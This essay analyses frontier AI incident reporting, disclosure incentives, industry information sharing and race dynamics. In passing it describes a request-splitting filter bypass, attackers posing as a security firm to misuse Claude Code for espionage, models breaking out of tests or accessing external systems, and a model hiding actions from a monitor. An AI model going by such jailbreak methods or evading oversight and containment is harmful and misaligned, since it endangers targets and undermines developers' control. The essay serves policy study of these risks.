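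For AI, these results favour a short early notice followed by a fuller account. If thieves have copied one company's model weights, a rough notice is enough for officials to make their first decision, whether to warn other companies. Deciding how to redesign a safeguard requires knowing the cause. The EU Code of Practice calls for both the notice and the fuller account, while California's form covers only the notice.

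Accuracy matters because false alarms cause needless delays. Doubling the number of false alarms reduces the gain in the example from 1.0 to 0.6. If more than about 36% of developers without the flaw receive a report, the developer does best to ignore reports.

The Stanford slide also contains the claim that free information cannot make anyone worse off, which is true of a decision-maker who knows how far to trust it. If the rival passed on only the false alarms and withheld every report of a real flaw, while the developer still trusted the reports it received, the expected cost would rise to 2.9, compared with 2.5 without reporting. Someone therefore has to check the reports.

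Reporting can be incomplete because reports are missing or because they lack details. If the rival withholds half of its reports, perhaps for fear of lawsuits or lost customers, the gain halves. Silence is also less reassuring, because hearing nothing lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 5% to only 3.7%, compared with 2.3% when every report gets through. If a report doesn't explain which safeguard failed, the developer can't tell whether its own model shares the weakness, so a report that would have changed the decision may no longer do so.

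A report helps only if the recipient understands it. If the developer overlooks or misreads half of the reports it receives, the gain is again 0.5. If the rival also withholds half of its reports, the gain falls to 0.25.

Finally, the recipient needs the power and the motive to act on a report, and even the best report can't replace either. A rival's warning may convince a company's safety team, but if the team can't delay a release, the release goes ahead. The developer may also lack a motive to delay, because it bears the whole loss from delay, while much of the harm from a release may fall on other people. After the original report, the expected harm of releasing is 12 and the loss from delay is 4. If the developer would bear less than a third of the harm, it expects to lose less by releasing than by delaying, so it releases. The report changed the developer's beliefs but not its decision,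 and a regulator with its own version of the calculation would have to intervene.

These conditions explain most of what Kolt and colleagues ask of a government recipient. They don't explain the demand that it be able to keep secrets, because nothing in the example can leak. A real report on how to get past a safeguard could help an attacker if it leaked.

### How disclosure enters people's routines

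In the release example, the recipient of the report can prevent the harm directly. Public disclosure usually works by pressing someone else to act. For example, a diner can't clean a restaurant's kitchen, but he can eat elsewhere, and the owner may then clean it to win him back.

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe disclosure as an "action cycle" with six steps, and the cycle can break at any of them. A government requires disclosure, and an organisation publishes the information. Potential users take in the information and then act on it. The organisation notices what they did and changes its behaviour.

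Disclosure can have an effect without being effective. A nutrition label meant to prevent heart disease has an effect if shoppers switch to biscuits with fewer calories, but it has not served its purpose if those biscuits are high in saturated fat. A reporting requirement that led AI companies to test less would also have an effect, but a harmful one.

On this account, the most important factor is whether the information becomes "embedded" in the way people already make decisions. This depends on whether it is useful for their own goals, fits when, where and how they decide, and is something they can understand. These three conditions must hold both for the people who use the information and for the organisation that has to notice their response and react to it.

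Los Angeles County's restaurant grades come close to the ideal. Since 1997, restaurants have had to display an A, B or C for hygiene in the window, where people can see it as they choose a place to eat. Early research by Jin and Leslie, which Fung and colleagues cite, found that restaurants with good grades earned more and those with a C earned less. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses.

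Other policies failed because one condition was not met. American law requires large companies to give workers 60 days' notice of a plant closure. The notice is simple and highly relevant, but it comes long after managers have made their decision, when workers have little chance to change it. Employers also have to provide data sheets on dangerous chemicals at work, but in one study workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Even a worker who understands the sheet may find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use another chemical.

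Most of the six conditions have a counterpart in Fung and colleagues' account of embedding. Value corresponds to relevance, and also to power, since people ignore information when they have no real choice. Fit includes timeliness, and comprehensibility corresponds to the ability to understand. Accuracy and completeness have no direct counterpart, because Fung and colleagues define embedding on the assumption that the information is accurate, and they treat manipulation as a separate obstacle. That assumption is harder to make for frontier AI, because the developer often runs the tests, writes the report and holds the only evidence anyone could use to check it.

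Their emphasis on routine adds to the six conditions, because a rival's warning could meet all six and still sit unread in a shared inbox. It is more likely to change a release if it reaches the meeting where managers approve releases and is written in terms of the risk thresholds they already use.

Fung and colleagues rated the effectiveness of eight American disclosure policies. They rated three as highly effective: company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage lending data. Nutrition labels, pollution reports and workplace chemical safety sheets were moderately effective, while plant closure notices and two states' reports on patient safety were ineffective. In the highly effective policies, the information had generally become part of people's and organisations' routine decisions.

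This is useful evidence but not a strict test, because there were only eight cases and the same researchers scored both how far the information was embedded and how well each policy worked. Embedding also can't fully explain why some policies worked better than others. The researchers gave pollution reports and patient safety reports the same embedding scores, low among users and low to moderate among disclosers, but rated the pollution reports moderately effective and the patient safety reports ineffective.

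The mortgage case may be the most instructive for AI, because specialists were the main users of the data. Banks must disclose their lending patterns so that outsiders can detect discrimination. Few mortgage applicants look at the figures, but community groups and federal regulators do. Banks largely ignore the data day to day, but their executives become highly sensitive to it when they want to merge with another bank, because they must then show that their bank meets community lending requirements.

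The disclosed figures thus mattered most when the bank needed something from a recipient of them. The reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois don't put frontier developers in that position, because a company can release a model without waiting for the recipient's approval.

### Benefits that the calculation misses

The value-of-information calculation covers only what happens after someone receives a report, so it leaves out the deterrent effect that Kolt and colleagues expect from a duty to report. Suppose the prospect of reporting made the developer in the example more careful and cut the chance of a flaw from 5% to 4%. Its expected cost would fall from 2.5 to 2.0 even without reports from a rival, the same reduction it gets when a rival shares half of its reports.

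Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that companies anticipate disclosure in this way. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw their first disclosures. Food companies likewise introduced healthier products before nutrition labels became compulsory. The promised cuts may not have happened, and the companies may have had other reasons to act. But if companies do change their behavior before they have to report, counting the reports that led someone to act will understate what the reporting duty achieved.

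Preparing a report can also inform the organisation that writes it. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said they were seeing the total for the first time. A frontier developer's safety team already knows its test results, but the people who decide on a release may not have studied them closely.

Public trust is harder to include in the calculation. Executives of listed companies generally support financial reporting, partly because it helps them win investors' trust and raise money more cheaply. Reliable reports could help a careful AI developer convince customers that its model is safe. Those reports would change customers' decisions about whom to deal with, rather than the developer's decision about a flaw. Trust is a benefit only if the developer deserves it, and a reassuring report that nobody has checked may lead customers to rely on an unsafe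 model.

Finally, the calculation requires someone to list the possible choices in advance. A commenter who was studying operations research wrote, in response to the LessWrong forum post *value of information four examples*, that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world" in which the decision-maker already has a complete picture. The commenter added that in a problem such as choosing a career, working out the options is probably harder than picking one.

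It can be hard to tell in advance which AI safety reports will be useful. A report that a model hid its actions from a monitoring system might change nothing this year, because nobody has a better monitoring system. Two years later, a researcher who compares it with ten similar reports might find the common cause and develop a fix. A regulator that kept only immediately useful reports would have discarded the first one by then.

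This is a good reason to keep some records that have no immediate use, but an official could cite it to justify almost any demand. Reports take time to write and read, and sensitive ones can leak. The reason is strongest for events that are rare and hard to reconstruct later, such as a model's escape from its developer's control, and weakest for routine data that a company could still supply on request.

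## How reports improve developers' own risk decisions

Developers make most of the decisions that determine how dangerous a frontier model is, usually before a regulator has anything to react to. Reporting could improve those decisions even if no official reads the reports. A developer may discover a problem while writing its own report, learn of one from a competitor's report, or take more care to avoid looking worse than its competitors.

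### Writing a report about one's own models

A company that has to explain in writing why its model is safe enough must test the model, connect the results to a conclusion, and have someone sign the document. Engineers call this kind of document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. Unlike a table of test scores, a safety case has to explain why the results justify a release, so a colleague can point to the step that fails.

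Since February 2026, Anthropic's own rules for managing catastrophic risks have required a similar document, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. The July 2026 version of these rules, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires each report to describe how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

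Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and judge whether the assessment is good enough for the company's plans. They then send the report, along with criticism from inside the company, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so a manager who leaves out an awkward result can expect some of them to notice.

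In each report, Anthropic must also describe any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it claimed to have in the previous one, and review decisions it made between the two reports to use powerful models internally. For example, if it wrote in February that a filter was running, it must describe in August any noteworthy lapse in that filter.

In August 2026 this led to an embarrassing correction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had been off for eleven months of contractor chats and downgraded its own February safety verdict. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, adds that the company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic may have found the filter gap while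 drafting the report, or it may have found it some other way and used the report to admit it. Either way, the company put on record that its February assessment had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

In an earlier report, on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly admitted that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered the errors tolerable for that model but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". A safety team can cite a statement like that when it asks for staff or time.

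A weakness of self-examination is that the people who write the report work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic tried an external check in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared alongside an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR examined that argument with non-public material supplied by Anthropic and found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but METR's finding shows that a company can complete a risk report and still produce reasoning that an informed outsider rejects.

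Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The Trust can also ask for one.

### Did a decision depend on it?

It is hard to identify a release or training run that a developer visibly changed because of one of these documents, partly because of when they are published. Anthropic's policy does not tie Risk Reports to individual releases, so a model can launch between two reports, although a significantly more capable model needs its own published analysis. Before launching Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model but planned to publish it shortly after the launch. Managers may have read the report beforehand, but outsiders could compare its argument with the release decision only after that decision had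 been made.

Anthropic now publishes much more of its reasoning about risk than it used to, but it has promised less about what it will do if it finds serious risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2026 version replaced that commitment with a judgement about risks and benefits, because Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers could set the pace.

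The clearest recent change of course came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. The pause followed internal tests in which an unreleased model had accessed external systems. In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases before training runs, which would move the written argument to a stage when the company can still easily act on it. A safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. But the developer can already test whether the training environment is sealed off from the internet, which would have been more useful to know in the summer of 2026.

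The reports may still be useful, since a team may fix a safeguard before it has to describe it in public. To make such effects visible, a developer could write down before testing which results would lead it to delay release, and publish those criteria with the results. Readers could then see whether the developer had come close to its own limit.

Even without that, outsiders learn things they had no other way to know. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) noted that the August 2026 report revealed that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model known until then. California's law would not have required a public report on that model until its release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing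 alarming things that it didn't have to. He added the condition that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

### From one company's finding to another's fix

A developer can also use another developer's findings. Suppose testers at one company find that users can bypass a safety filter by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The company sends a competitor a description of the method and some examples. The competitor tries the examples on its own model. If they work, it searches its logs for customers who have used the method, adjusts its filter, and tests the new filter against variations not in the original report. Ideally, it then tells the first company which fix worked.

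The steps in this chain need different people and different information. A researcher can reproduce the trick, but someone with access to customer logs has to search them, an engineer has to change the filter, and a manager may have to hold back a release until that is done. The researcher can start experimenting from a general description, but the log search requires a pattern specific enough to separate attackers from ordinary customers.

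The best public example of one company's finding prompting another to search came in July 2026. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, and it found incidents of its own, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic already had all the evidence but had lacked a reason to look through it.

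This kind of report can therefore be useful even without technical detail, as long as the recipient has kept its records. But most of the later steps require detail, as an episode from the year before shows.

### A warning that defenders found too thin

In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on what it described as the first known cyber-espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its detection of such activity.

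Another AI developer could use this account to check its own monitoring. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and had broken the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. The same method would probably work against a developer that reviews each request separately rather than a customer's whole sequence of requests.

Security researchers complained that the report gave them too little to act on. It contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Without these, a hospital's security team could learn from the report that AI-run attacks were possible, but couldn't use it to check whether an intruder had been on its own network. The missing details also made it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's claim about how much the AI had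 done by itself.

Anthropic could have had good reasons to leave the attackers' prompts and traces out of its public report. Publishing the prompts would have taught others to copy the attackers, and publishing the traces would have shown the attackers which ones to change. Anthropic could still have shared these details in confidence with other AI companies and network defenders. It may have done so, but readers can't tell from the public report.

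### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The main confidential channel between AI companies is their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members all signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or run a cyberattack.

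Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, and by May 2026 it covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a competitor's jailbreak to test its own model or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

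It is much less clear what the channel has achieved. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop material on handling requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous research in biology and cybersecurity. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any improvement or company, or give the number of reports. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had earlier written in its comparison of AI companies' safety practices that details of the agreement's implementation and use were "unclear".

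The Forum has to keep some details secret, because a list of repaired jailbreaks would show attackers what to try on models outside the Forum. But it could publish the number of warnings shared, the proportion of recipients that found the same flaw in their own models, and the median time to a fix without naming anyone or revealing anything useful to attackers. Until it does, its claim of success is no better supported than a company's unverified claim about its own model.

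Outsiders know most about the Forum's use in detecting model copying. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors that harvest a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A longer version in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, says that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies say that an imitation may lack the original's safeguards, but they could also lose a great deal of money from copying. The case therefore shows that the channel can work when sharing suits every member's business. It is weaker evidence that a company would use the channel to report a flaw that would embarrass it.

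The Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like its own, because overly broad legal duties would overwhelm officials with reports and discourage companies from speaking freely. If legislators followed that advice, what a developer learned about near misses would depend on whether it was a member. Public rules don't currently fill this gap. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that even the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, and recommends that regulators ensure this happens.

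In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a wider scheme for reporting AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The scheme is still a draft, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, it would notify affected organisations and turn reports into reusable tests and detection rules. Ready-made tests would save every recipient from reconstructing the problem from a description.

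### Testing a competitor's models

Companies can also test each other's models directly instead of relying on reports. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

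Neither company's models did better on every test. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did considerably better. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

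Developers tend to train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests they run every week. A competitor's staff have different concerns, so their tests may catch problems that the developer's own tests miss. The exercise also provided some verification, because each company published findings about the other that it had no commercial reason to soften.

The exercise probably had little effect on decisions. Both companies had already released the models tested, so the results could inform only later ones. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it launched that model in early August, only weeks after the tests, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. To change a release, the exercise would have to cover unreleased models, which companies are far more reluctant to show to a competitor.

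### Comparison, and who joins

Published reports let outsiders compare companies, and Kolt and colleagues expect this to push less careful companies to invest in safety. There is some sign that companies imitate each other. Anthropic (2026) claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own after it published the first version of its scaling policy in 2023. But Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as an influence, and governments were pressing all three companies at the time, so its example was at most one cause among several.

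Comparing companies can also penalize the wrong one. After the August 2026 Risk Report, headlines described Anthropic's missing filters. Any competitor with the same gap but no such report avoided that coverage. As long as disclosure is voluntary, readers who rank companies by the failures they admit will rank the candid ones lowest, which gives those companies' executives a reason to disclose less. Requiring all companies to report the same things would reduce this problem, because a company that stayed silent would be breaking the rules.

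Weak safeguards at some developers can even reduce the pressure on others. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. To make that argument, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, and if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. These precautions are sensible, but a developer's safeguards are still easier to defend when its competitors' safeguards look worse.

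Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule for confidential sharing, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This stops a company from collecting everyone's warnings while hiding its own failures, and gives it a reason to join. They also suggest that each developer pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith.

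The rule attracts companies that expect to learn roughly as much as they reveal. A leading developer with the best testers may expect to share more than it learns. A company that hardly tests its models has little to contribute, and may prefer not to hear about flaws that would be expensive to fix. Others can wait for the public version of a warning. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. Chinese developers are outside the Forum too, and reports of its work against copying may deter them from applying.

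Reciprocity is also hard to enforce. A member could meet its obligation by sharing trivial jailbreaks and withholding serious ones, and the other members could not easily find out. A deposit helps only if someone can judge whether a contribution is in good faith.

A more serious problem is that exclusion harms people who had no part in the decision. If a company stays out of the scheme and never learns that a common safeguard fails, criminals can keep using its model to harm others. Requiring companies to contribute in return makes sense for detailed test results and tools that cost a lot to produce. But when several models probably share a severe flaw, members would do better to warn every developer able to fix it, including those that have contributed nothing. The Forum has announced that it will try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

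### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

In a race, more information may not be an advantage for the company that receives it, even if the reports are accurate. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, set by chance, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. How much safety the teams give up depends on their "enmity", which is 0 if a team is equally happy for a competitor to win and 1 if it considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster.

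When two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the weaker team drops its safety level to 0 because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader can then set its safety level equal to its lead and still win. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it is ahead by only 0.02, the chance is 98%. A team that didn't know how close the other was would have been less tempted to cut its safety so far.

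The table below gives the average chance of disaster for two such teams. Capabilities vary more in the second row, so safety has less effect on which team wins.

| Range of capabilities | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. The last two columns are the relevant comparison for reporting, because a developer knows its own test results with or without a reporting requirement. Between those columns, risk does not increase in one row and rises by less than ten percentage points in the other. Most of the danger comes from each team learning its own capabilities, which no reporting rule can undo.

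The model is also much simpler than the AI industry. It has a single race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Actual developers release one AI system after another, and a company in fourth place can release one that helps a terrorist.

In a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing capabilities can either raise or lower the risk, depending on the conditions of the race. Competitors who discover that they are level have a reason to take more chances, while a developer that discovers it is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

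Anthropic's policy contains a commitment of the second kind. If the company has, or is about to have, a model capable of automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can only keep that promise if it knows something about its competitors' progress. But nobody can know beforehand whether a disclosure will show a clear lead or a competitor only a month behind. In the second case, the commitment would not apply and the temptation to hurry would be strongest.

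Information about safeguards carries less of this risk. Suppose a competitor shares a technique that halves the speed a team must give up for each unit of safety. The leader that was ahead by 0.3 can now reach a safety level of 0.6 without losing its lead, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%, without anyone learning who is ahead. A company could use the technique to go faster rather than to make its model safer. A warning about a hazard instead gives every team that had underestimated the danger a reason to be more careful.

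This supports Kolt and colleagues' proposal to share training plans only with governments, but hazards and safeguards with competitors as well. That separation is hardest to maintain for dangerous capabilities. If a developer tells its competitors that its new model can carry out a cyberattack without help, it warns them of a hazard but also reveals how far it has progressed. The Forum's agreement covers this kind of information, and its announcement explicitly refers to sharing "capability advances". A developer could reveal less by giving competitors the test and the safeguard, so that they can examine their own models, and giving its own score only to a government body.

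## Why developers withhold or avoid information, and what corrects it

A developer that keeps its test scores from competitors may be trying not to intensify a race, or it may have bad scores. Outsiders have to guess which. In the early 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that outsiders can guess well enough to make companies disclose everything, even without a law requiring it. If that were true of AI, many reporting duties would be unnecessary.

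### Silence as bad news

Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and the risk to customers ranges from grade 1, the safest, to grade 5 (all figures in these examples are invented). Customers pay more for a safer model. If nobody publishes a grade, customers assume every model is average, a 3. The developers with grades 1 and 2 have safer models than customers assume, so they publish their grades.

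Customers can now work out that the three silent developers have an average grade of 4, which gives the one with grade 3 a reason to publish. The remaining two average 4.5, so the developer with grade 4 publishes too. Everybody then knows that the last silent developer has grade 5.

Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if outsiders know that every developer has a result and treat silence as a sign of a bad one. Developers must also be able to prove their results at little or no cost.

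The argument fails if a developer might be silent because it never ran the test. Suppose there are also five untested developers, whose models average 3 as well. If the tested developers with grades 1, 2 and 3 publish, the five untested developers and the two with grades 4 and 5 stay silent, and these seven average about 3.4. The developers with grades 4 and 5 would each look worse if they published, so they don't. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe such companies as riding "on the coattails" of companies that don't know their own risk.

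Developers that haven't tested their models lose out, because customers treat those models as slightly riskier than they are. They would like to prove they have no bad result to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume these developers can't, because a private auditor can't tell whether a company has information that it denies having. A government has a better chance of finding out, since it can demand documents and question people under oath.

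This explanation comes from research on company accounts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing earnings. One reason he gave was that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news. Jung and Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea and found that managers sometimes reveal that they had been withholding information. This happens when investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared.

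Something similar could happen in AI. Suppose a journalist shows that a common jailbreak works on many models, and customers start to assume that any model without a published result is worse than a 4. The developer with grade 4 now gains by publishing its result. But if the test is six months old, publishing also reveals that the developer withheld the result for that long.

As testing becomes more common, developers with bad results find it harder to pass as untested. If customers knew that nine in ten developers had tested, developers whose models received grade 4 would publish, and only those with grade 5 would withhold their results. Customers would then treat a silent developer's model as about 4.3. A regulator can therefore put some pressure on a company to publish by establishing that it ran a certain test, even without seeing the result.

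### Readers who trust silence too much

Unravelling also fails if readers don't think hard enough about what they haven't been told. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. One player had private information and could disclose it to another player, who then had to act. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the other player to do, and on average their expectations were correct. Many players who received no information were not suspicious enough, at least until they had repeated feedback.

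In the earlier example of five developers that have all tested, suppose half of the customers treat a silent developer as average and the other half reason correctly. If the developers with grades 4 and 5 stay silent, the first half assign each a grade of 3 and the second half assign each a 4.5, for an average of 3.75. The developer with grade 4 is now better off staying silent, even though everyone knows it has a result.

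Customers of an AI company are unlikely to get the repeated feedback that would make them more suspicious of missing results. They could use a model for years without learning what its biological-weapons tests found, and if they found out through a catastrophe, it would be too late. Officials could instead make it a rule to treat a missing result as a bad one until the company shows otherwise. That would put pressure on a developer only if the officials controlled something it wanted, such as a government contract.

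### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

The obvious remedy for silence is to require companies to disclose what they know. But companies can also respond by choosing to know less.

Suppose a developer's model is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, and a test would show which. The developer will earn $16 million if customers believe the model is low-risk and $4 million if they believe it is high-risk. If nobody knows, and customers are sure that nobody knows, the developer will earn $9 million.

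| Rule | Average profit if the developer tests | Profit if it doesn't test | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must publish the result | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| It may stay silent | $11.5 million | $7 million | $4.5 million |

Under the first rule, the developer earns $16 million after a good result and $4 million after a bad one, or $10 million on average. Under the second, it publishes a good result and hides a bad one. Customers distrust silence, so a silent developer earns $7 million instead of $9 million, whether or not it has tested. A $1.5 million test is therefore worth running only if the developer may hide a bad result.

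Polinsky and Shavell show that this holds generally in their model. Companies test more when they may withhold the results, because they can hide bad ones and because those that don't test draw suspicion. A company that must publish also tends to test less than would be best for society, because customers keep part of the benefit. In the simplest version of the model, in which demand falls steadily as the price rises, the company gets half of what the test is worth to society. The test in the example would then be worth $2 million to society but only $1 million to the developer that has to publish, which would still not spend $1.5 million on it.

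Polinsky and Shavell find that either requiring companies to publish what they know or letting them stay silent can be better for society, and they could not find a simple test for which will be. With a duty to publish, customers learn everything the company knows and can take silence to mean it has nothing to report. Without one, companies know more but share only the good news.

Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), reached a firmer conclusion. It found that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and that society gains from making sellers disclose. Both papers find that letting companies stay silent encourages them to look for information, but they differ on whether the extra searching is worthwhile.

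Frontier AI differs from both models. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, buyers suffer the harm, so they pay more for a product that has passed its tests. If an AI model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. Customers may therefore pay little extra for a good result on a biological-weapons test, so the developer has little commercial reason to run it, whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, and letting it hide bad results would lead to little extra testing. This weakens the case for voluntary disclosure where the risks are most severe.

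However, the company in the model cannot change a risk after learning about it, so a bad result that it hides benefits no one. A real developer can respond to a hidden result by training its AI system further or adding a safeguard. Private testing is therefore more valuable than in the model, and a reporting duty that discourages it does more harm.

### Making developers find out

One way to keep companies testing is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that buyers then stop caring about the risk, because they expect compensation, and a disclosure duty makes no difference. The company still gains from knowing the risk, since it will have to pay for the harm. If users can reduce the harm by being careful, the company has a reason to tell them even bad news.

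A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless, has no such effect in the model. Companies take just enough care to avoid liability and still have the same reasons to hide bad results.

The case for strict liability is weaker for catastrophes. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a company that would go bankrupt in the worst case has little financial reason to study how likely that case is.

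The more direct remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should also make them disclose the results. But they doubt that regulators know enough to set testing requirements well. American rules require bicycle makers to test whether brakes work for a 150-pound rider, but not whether they work for a heavier one or how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test how poisonous the smoke is.

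A rule on testing AI models would have the same weakness, and developers could exploit it. A developer told to test whether its model can write attack code might ask the model a few questions, without giving it the tools or extra training that a serious attacker would use, and truthfully report that the model failed. The biosecurity appendix by Kolt and colleagues suggests a partial answer, which is to have developers report how many testers they used, what skills the testers had, and how they adapted the model for the test. Readers can then tell whether a model failed after weeks of expert effort or after a brief test.

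American drug rules show that a government can require companies to report bad test results before anyone has been hurt. As Polinsky and Shavell note, companies developing a new drug must report any finding from laboratory animals that suggests a significant risk to people. They can't avoid this duty by not testing, because they need test results to get the drug approved. Frontier developers in the United States don't need approval to release a model, so they could avoid a duty copied from drug law by not testing.

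### What nobody detects

A developer can also lack information without having chosen to avoid it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes how companies monitor their models in layers. Fast filters screen requests and answers as they arrive, slower programs examine suspicious conversations more thoroughly, and companies periodically review stored logs for what the filters missed.

These layers miss many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure may not carry over to safety failures, which may be harder for users to notice than a service that stops working. Users may not know, for example, that a model has given a stranger dangerous instructions.

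Evidence of an incident can also be scattered across several companies. The developer may see only a series of requests, while the business that built an application on the model sees what the application did, and the victim sees the damage. Mature high-risk industries search systematically for near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing this.

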